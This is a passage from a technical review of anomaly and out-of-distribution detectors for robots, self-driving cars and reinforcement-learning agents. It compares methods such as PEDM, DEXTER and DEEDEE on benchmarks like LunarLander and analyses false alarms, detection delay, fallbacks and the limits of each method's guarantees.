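The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. These averages are somewhat optimistic because the best score for each setting was chosen after the test.

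Xu and colleagues use successful runs to set a separate threshold for each moment of a run, so that no more than about 5% of new successful runs should ever cross a threshold. If false alarms did stay at 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that the detector caught 57% of failures. The share of correct alarms would then depend on how often the robot fails. On the can task in familiar conditions, where 2% of runs fail, only 19% of alarms would be correct, which could make the detector a nuisance. On frame assembly with the raised camera, where 47% fail, 91% would be correct, and the detector could be useful.

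The 5% limit also assumes that conditions stay the same. When the real arms started with a crumpled or green towel, most scores raised false alarms on many successful runs, and in some cases on nearly all of them. The team got better results by setting a new threshold from successful runs in the changed conditions, but a robot in a new situation has no such runs.

Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes might deserve an alarm because the arms were slow or jerky. That is reasonable for a robot working near people, but it changes the definition of failure after the test. Someone who only wants a folded towel would still count the alarm as false.

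#### Early in the run or early enough

logpZO usually raised its alarm in less time than an average successful run takes, and it was among the three fastest scores in seven of the eight simulated settings. STAC usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have ended. It also needed 256 predicted action plans at each step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

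However, Xu and colleagues measure detection time from the start of the run, not from the failure. If a successful run takes 20 seconds and the arm drops a nut after 10, an alarm at 12 seconds counts as fast, although it comes two seconds after the drop. In their examples, the score rises as the nut slips from the gripper, as the hammer falls or as a fold goes wrong, so the method is detecting failures in progress rather than predicting them.

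Late detection can still be useful. A robot arm that has dropped a nut can stop and wait for help, and engineers can use the recording to see what went wrong. An alarm is much less useful after a car has left the road.

### What a fallback needs

An alarm prevents a failure only if the agent has a better action available and enough time to take it. Stocco and Calzana scored recorded images and left the response for future work, so their results do not show how many crashes SelfOracle would prevent. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour on a dry road takes about two seconds to brake to a stop, so four seconds is enough. A passenger who has been reading may need longer than that to understand the situation and steer.

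The fallback should also not depend on the input that caused the alarm. If rain has made a camera-based distance estimate unreliable, another controller that uses the same estimate will fail too, but one that uses radar might not.

The simplest response is to stop. *GONet* (2018) used a visual detector as an automatic emergency stop for an indoor robot, to keep it from colliding with things or falling down stairs. This works because a slow robot in a corridor is usually safe when it stands still. Stopping is not usually safe for a car in the fast lane or a drone in the air, so each needs a fallback that is safe given its state when the detector raises an alarm.

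*Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots* suggests that a robot either avoid the novel place or stop and get help from a person. *SCALE* (2024) describes a method for avoidance that predicts several possible future states, estimates the novelty of each with random network distillation, and steers the robot towards the most familiar. In outdoor tests, this brought a robot back to its route and on to its goal without human help. The method suits a robot that has left a known path, but it may be less useful when rain has started, because every nearby place may then be equally unfamiliar.

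The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how disruptive the fallback is. Richter and Roy's robot lost only some speed when it reverted to its safe behaviour. If false alarms covered 10% of the distance in a familiar building, its journey would take 0.9/1.5 + 0.1 = 0.70 times as long as with the safe behaviour alone, making it 43% faster than that behaviour instead of 50%. A detector with many false alarms is therefore good enough for this robot. If each alarm instead called a human operator, SelfOracle's 2.5 false alarms for every correct one in bad weather would be a burden, and its 55 false alarms an hour in good weather would be unworkable.

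A fallback that sacrifices little performance also lets the agent reduce later alarms. Richter's *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* describes a robot that can start with no training, move cautiously, label its own data and gradually become familiar with more environments. The navigation network and the autoencoder both have to learn from the new images. If only the autoencoder did, the alarms would stop even though the robot was no better at navigating in those environments.

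## Changed dynamics and unfamiliar trajectories

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the agent brakes, and a moment later the speed is still 20. Both speeds and the decision to brake are normal on their own, but the braking should have slowed the car. To find this fault, a detector has to look at the whole transition, that is, the current state s_t, the action a_t and the next state s_{t+1} together.

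### Predicting the response to an action

An action-conditioned model f forecasts the next state from the current state and the action. It learns from transitions that occur during normal operation, and the novelty score is its prediction error:

e_t = ‖s_{t+1} − f(s_t, a_t)‖²

In a simple version of the example, the accelerator raises the speed by 1 at each step and the brake lowers it by 1. The agent uses both equally often, in response to traffic that cannot be inferred from the speed. The table gives the squared errors of four ideal models.

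| Model | Accelerating, 20 to 21 | Braking, 20 to 19 | Failed brakes, 20 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for single speeds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast from speed alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecast from speed and action | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear autoencoder for whole transitions | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

If a model predicts the next speed without the action as an input, its best forecast is that the speed will not change, so failed brakes fit the forecast better than working ones. An autoencoder can detect the fault if it reconstructs the speed, the action and the next speed together. Normal transitions lie on the plane where the next speed equals the old speed plus the change expected from the action, and failed brakes produce a point off that plane.

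A model can only learn the effects of actions the agent takes. If the agent always brakes at the same speeds, the model can forecast the next speed from the current one and ignore the action. Its forecasts may then be wrong when a backup controller brakes at other speeds, and the detector may raise alarms about a car that is working properly.

### How the agent changes its own data

An agent's actions affect the next state it observes, whereas a document stays the same whatever a filter does with it. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane. At each step, the policy steers by a = −0.5x. The new position is normally x + a, so the car halves its distance from the centre.

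If a fault doubles the effect of steering, the new position is x + 2a = 0, so the car goes straight to the centre and its positions look more normal than before. The action-conditioned squared error is 0.25 at x = 1 but falls to zero at the centre, where the policy stops steering. If the fault instead multiplies the effect by five, the car swings from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25 and soon leaves the road. The same kind of fault can therefore make the states more or less familiar, depending on its size and the policy.

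To reproduce this, the fault has to be present while the agent is running, because the later actions in an edited recording of a healthy car would not respond to the fault.

### Forecasts from past observations

Most tests of such detectors use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposed an early set of tests that change the physical parameters of simulated tasks.

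In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built a larger dataset from seven simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. For each task, they recorded 10,000 normal runs and 1,000 runs for each of eight faults, which began at a random moment. Four faults affected the sensors: random noise, shutdown, wrong calibration and slow drift. The other four changed the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity and altered machine parts.

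The experiments excluded faults that made the agent crash almost immediately, because those are trivial to detect. The remaining faults still mattered to the task. The lander's average reward fell from 213.5 to 185.8 with sensor noise and to 81.0 with altered engines. This is some support for premise 3, that the novelties a detector finds are the important ones.

Danesh and Fern compared three kinds of predictor:

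- A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each of which uses a short window of recent observations.
- A deterministic recurrent network outputs a single forecast based on the whole history.
- A recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) outputs samples from a distribution of possible next values. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls, so drawing random shares produces random samples.

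None of the three receives the agent's action. With a fixed policy, past observations often indicate what the agent will do, so the missing action matters less than in the braking example.

The score is the average distance between the actual observation and the forecasts of five separately trained models, with eight samples from each RIQN. Averaging can hide a novelty when normal outcomes are random. Suppose a gust always pushes the lander one metre left or right, with equal probability, and half of the samples predict each direction. A normal push then scores 1, but no push at all also scores 1, although it never happens in normal data.

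The RIQN had similar average AUROCs when forecasting 1, 10 or 20 steps ahead. Longer forecasts helped with slow sensor drift, which barely changes the readings from one step to the next, but they delay detection. Danesh and Fern concluded that the detectors could be improved significantly on most faults.

### Ensembles of dynamics models

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), a detector that also uses the agent's action. They wrongly describe Danesh and Fern's anomalies as only observational noise, though half of them changed the dynamics.

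1. Record transitions while the agent follows its normal policy, and hold some of them out.
2. Train five networks, each on a different random resample of the rest. Given a state and an action, each network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution for every number in the next state.
3. At each step, draw 200 possible next states from each network and compute their 1,000 squared distances to the actual next state.
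4. Combine these distances into one score, and compare it with a threshold from the held-out transitions.

The variances represent randomness in the environment, while disagreement among the networks indicates a lack of training data.

The detector's sensitivity depends on how step 4 combines the distances. In the gust example, the lowest distance would be 0 for a push in either direction and 1 for no push, while the average could not separate these cases. But a network with a Gaussian output cannot represent two separate outcomes. It would spread its samples between them, so some would land close to no push, and a detector using the lowest distance would miss the novelty.

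Haider and colleagues also propose that the detector should raise an alarm when a change is severe and the policy's performance suffers, but not when the change is minor and the policy performs as well as before. This rule builds premise 3 into the definition, but prediction error contains no information about reward. A change in the lander's weight could produce a large error even if the policy still lands safely.

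Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) report in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that PEDM beat the RIQN on almost all of Haider's tests with changed dynamics and tied with it on Danesh and Fern's tests.

### Noise that is correlated over time

Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish between sensory anomalies, which change only the agent's observations (e.g. dust on a camera lens), and semantic anomalies, which change the environment's dynamics (e.g. altered gravity).

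They argue that earlier tests relied too much on noise that is independent from one step to the next. Dust causes a run of similar errors instead. They model this with noise that depends on its own past:

Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t

Here ε_t is fresh random noise, and φ = 0.95 gives a strong correlation. In a variant, Y_t depends on Y_{t−2}, so the noise at even steps is unrelated to the noise at odd ones. Adding the noise to the observations creates a sensory anomaly, while adding it to the state before each transition creates a semantic one.

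A one-step predictor can completely miss a change in dynamics. Suppose the true state is constant and the normal observations contain independent noise with variance 1. The best forecast is the constant, with an average squared error of 1. If the noise becomes correlated but keeps the same variance, the same forecast still has an average squared error of 1, although the readings now vary slowly instead of jumping from one step to the next.

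Nasvytis and colleagues therefore built DEXTER, which describes the shape of the signal without forecasting it. For each number in the state, the tsfresh software library turns a window of recent values into 794 statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics by repeatedly splitting the data at random. A window that ends up alone after few splits counts as unusual. DEXTER averages the scores across all the numbers.

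### Two statistics instead of 794

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the isolation forests but replaced the 794 statistics with two: the mean of the window and the similarity of its last value to the others. With d as the sum of squared differences between the last value and each of the others, the similarity is

k = s × exp(−d/σ²)

where s and σ are settings. The windows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 0, 2) both have a mean of 1, but with s = 1.5 and σ² = 4 the similarity is 1.5 for the steady window and 0.2 for the alternating one.

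Training took about 2 seconds for DEEDEE, 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. DEEDEE trained about 600 times faster than DEXTER and about 110 times faster than PEDM. These times don't include scoring, which also needs to be fast while a control agent runs.

Aljaafari and colleagues also report an average accuracy gain of about 5 percentage points, which matches DEEDEE's lead over DEXTER when the observations contain correlated noise. The table shows their published AUROCs, averaged over groups of tests. Pusher and Reacher are simulated robot arms, and the minor and severe changes to them come from Haider and colleagues.

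| Tests | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations | 0.622 | 0.806 | 0.855 |
| Correlated noise in states | 0.569 | 0.697 | 0.791 |
| Pusher, minor changes | 0.740 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Pusher, severe changes | 0.748 | 0.838 | 0.824 |
| Reacher, minor changes | 0.640 | 0.760 | 0.694 |
| Reacher, severe changes | 0.892 | 0.708 | 0.678 |

DEEDEE's advantage is limited to correlated noise. On severe changes to Reacher's dynamics, the action-conditioned ensemble, PEDM, is much better than either alternative. With noise added to Reacher's observations, PEDM had AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.87 when each noise value depended on the previous one, but only 0.50 or 0.51 when it depended on the value two steps earlier. This drop is expected because PEDM uses only the latest state.

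The results for DEXTER and DEEDEE on Pusher and Reacher are suspicious, because both do slightly worse on severe changes than on minor ones. A detector that responds to a change should detect a larger one more easily. These tests compare scores after the fault with scores before it in the same run. If a score rises during a run even without a fault, it will separate the two periods whatever the fault is.

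It is also unclear whether the training runs were free of anomalies. Aljaafari and colleagues describe generating runs that each contain an anomaly, then say they generated the training runs by the same procedure. If the training runs did contain anomalies, the detectors were not learning from normal data alone.

### One lander and nine faults

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is a benchmark that controls for the passage of time. Its published test uses one policy for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that fires one of three engines or none at each step. The spacecraft's state has eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rate of rotation, and one for each of the two legs, showing whether it touches the ground.

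They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs and tested each on 20 runs per fault. A run lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault starts at step 166. Five of the nine faults are edits to recordings of normal flights. The other four act on the simulator during the flight, so the policy responds to their effects.

#### Comparing the same moment in two runs

A descending lander is in a different situation at step 400 than at step 100. A detector that output only the step number would score every step after 166 higher than every step before it, so the usual comparison would give it an AUROC of 1 even if no fault had occurred.

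Mittag and colleagues measured the size of this problem by pretending that a fault had started at step 166 in normal runs. Lyapunov divergence, a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had an AUROC of 0.812. Five others, including PEDM, had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. The autoencoder's was 0.457, so its anomaly score tended to fall slightly over time.

Their solution is to run the lander again with the same random seed but no fault, and compare the two runs' scores over the same steps after step 166. This reduced the average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance, but that of PEDM only from 0.935 to 0.874.

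The matched comparison can also underrate a detector. It pools all the later steps, so changes in the score over time can still mask a fault. Suppose the normal score equals the step number and a fault adds 10. The faulty run then scores higher at every step, but the pooled AUROC over 334 steps is only 0.53. A detector with a separate threshold for each moment, as Xu and colleagues used for robot arms, could easily catch this fault.

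When a fault acts during the flight, the faulty run's trajectory also diverges from the normal one. The normal lander may already be on the ground while the faulty one is still in the air, so a detector can do well by recognising the late landing instead of the changed dynamics. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include such consequences of a fault.

#### Which detectors did best

The table averages each detector's results over the nine faults. The false-positive rate is measured at a threshold that catches 95% of the steps after a fault, so an uninformative detector would get about 0.95. The delay is the number of steps before a detector's own threshold triggers an alarm, and a run without an alarm counts as 334 steps.

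| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics ensemble (PEDM) | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
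| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

PEDM ranks the steps best but raises its alarms very late. Most of the other detectors set their threshold at a high percentile, but PEDM uses the highest score on held-out normal transitions. This threshold is cautious, and many faulty steps do not exceed it. Premise 4 therefore fails for PEDM on several faults where its AUROC is good.

A short delay does not necessarily mean that a detector is good, because one that constantly raises alarms has no delay. On one fault, the cumulative sum was the fastest detector, although its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance.

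The next table gives the best detector for each fault.

| Fault | Simulated by | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in all readings | Editing | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Editing | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled over time | Editing | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift and wider spread | Editing | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
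| Delayed observations | Editing | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine command | Live fault | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Larger movement at each step | Live fault | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Larger movement, main engine only | Live fault | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Gradually larger movement | Live fault | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

Mittag and colleagues report the autoencoder's results as averages and ranges, not fault by fault. It was not the best detector for any fault, so the AUROCs in this table are upper limits for it, such as 0.697 on delayed observations and 0.636 on the main-engine fault. On average, its AUROC was 0.19 below the best detector's. Its false-positive rate ranged from 0.033 on its easiest fault to 0.949 on its hardest.

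PEDM's AUROC of 0.927 for larger movements depends on a very large fault, which multiplied every change in the state by 2.2. With a factor of 1.15, the AUROC was only 0.608.

#### Why two faults are so hard

Delayed observations are earlier states from the same flight, so each state is normal and so is the sequence. The only inconsistency is that the current action is recorded with past states. If the lander has been firing the same engine throughout, there is no inconsistency.

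The delay in this test may be harder to detect than a real one. It was added to a finished recording, so the policy flew with up-to-date observations. A policy with late observations would fire its engines at the wrong moments, and its flight might look very unusual. Danesh and Fern corrupted the observations before the policy received them, which is more realistic.

The main-engine fault enlarges movements only when the agent commands that engine, but Mittag and colleagues label every step after the start of the fault as anomalous. If the agent uses the main engine on 27% of steps, a detector that identified those steps perfectly but could not distinguish the others from normal steps would have an AUROC of 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.64. The labels may therefore account for much of PEDM's low score, but they do not explain why it failed to raise a timely alarm in any of the 20 runs.

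The stuck engine is also hard for PEDM to detect, because PEDM receives the action the policy commanded, not the one the engine carried out. Kernel density did better by detecting the unusual positions and speeds that followed. An engineer could tell from its alarm that the flight was abnormal, but not that an engine was stuck.

#### What one lander leaves open

Mittag and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the framework, not as a general ranking. LunarLander's state has only eight numbers, which favours kernel density because that method gets much worse as dimensions are added. A robot with a camera has thousands of inputs and often cannot observe everything that affects its next state. The neural networks also had little training data, at most 15,000 steps, whereas Danesh and Fern had 10,000 runs per task.

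The ranking would probably change in other environments. In the tests by Aljaafari and colleagues, PEDM was the best of the three detectors on severe changes to Reacher and the worst on severe changes to Pusher. Using only one policy is another limitation, since a different policy could correct a fault quickly or make it worse, as in the steering example.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about premise 3. The five faults made by editing could not have affected the landing, and the published tables do not show how often the other four caused a crash.

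### Guarantees for single transitions

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) tried to attach a guarantee to each alarm. Their detector uses several conditional variational autoencoders, which reconstruct the next state given the current state. The fixed policy determines the action from the current state, so the action is not a separate input. If another controller takes over, the detector's model of normal transitions no longer applies.

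The method sets a threshold from the pooled reconstruction errors of all the autoencoders on normal calibration transitions. A new transition raises an alarm only if its error exceeds the threshold in every autoencoder. If 5% of the pooled normal errors exceed the threshold, this rule gives false alarms on at most 5% of normal transitions. With five autoencoders whose errors were independent, the rate would be about 3 in 10 million. But a single autoencoder that reconstructs a fault well prevents the alarm. This could easily happen, since each autoencoder receives the next state as input and might learn to copy it.

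Prashant and colleagues assume that the calibration set is large and representative of the scores seen in training. A long recording of consecutive transitions may not meet this assumption, because neighbouring transitions are similar.

Calibration on normal transitions limits only false alarms, so they overstate the result when they describe it as a guaranteed true-positive rate for detecting unfamiliar transitions. In experiments, they report detecting up to 17% more than earlier methods, but the guarantee does not cover this improvement.

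Their definition of novelty is also unusually broad. It compares the actual next state with the expected one, so inherently unpredictable situations count as out-of-distribution. In the gust example, the expected push is zero and every normal push differs from it. That may suit an agent that should avoid unpredictable places, but it would cause constant false alarms where gusts are normal.

### World models as detectors

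A world model is a learned simulator. It compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action, so an agent can try out actions in the model before taking them. The robot detector AWARE, for example, compares a recurrent world model's forecasts with what happens.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses a world model's uncertainty instead of its prediction error, which is available only after an action has taken effect. The detector applies a threshold to the uncertainty about an imagined transition, so it can reject an action before the agent takes it.

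Uncertainty cannot replace prediction error. When a car's brakes fail, the speed and the decision to brake are both familiar, so the model confidently predicts that the car will slow down. The fault can be detected only by comparing that prediction with what the car does. Mittag and colleagues' results fit this distinction. Ensemble disagreement, which does not use the observed next state, had an average AUROC of 0.720, while PEDM, which compares its predictions with that state, had 0.874.

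The safety filter's threshold comes from conformal calibration on whole trajectories, because the transitions within a trajectory depend on each other. This calibration guarantees a limit on how often a normal trajectory will contain a false alarm, provided that the calibration trajectories are normal and exchangeable with new normal ones. The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar trajectories.

The paper nevertheless argues that a transition that scores above the threshold can reliably count as out-of-distribution, because normal data rarely produce such scores. This does not follow when unfamiliar trajectories are rare too. If 5% of normal trajectories raise an alarm and one trajectory in 100 is unfamiliar, at most 17% of the trajectories that raise an alarm are unfamiliar.

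Using the filter can also undermine its guarantee. The calibration trajectories come from data set aside when training the world model, before the filter has influenced any actions. Once the filter rejects actions, the agent takes different ones and reaches different states, so its new trajectories may no longer be exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. Engineers would need to recalibrate on normal runs with the filter on, then check that the new threshold had not changed the agent's behaviour enough to make those runs unrepresentative too.
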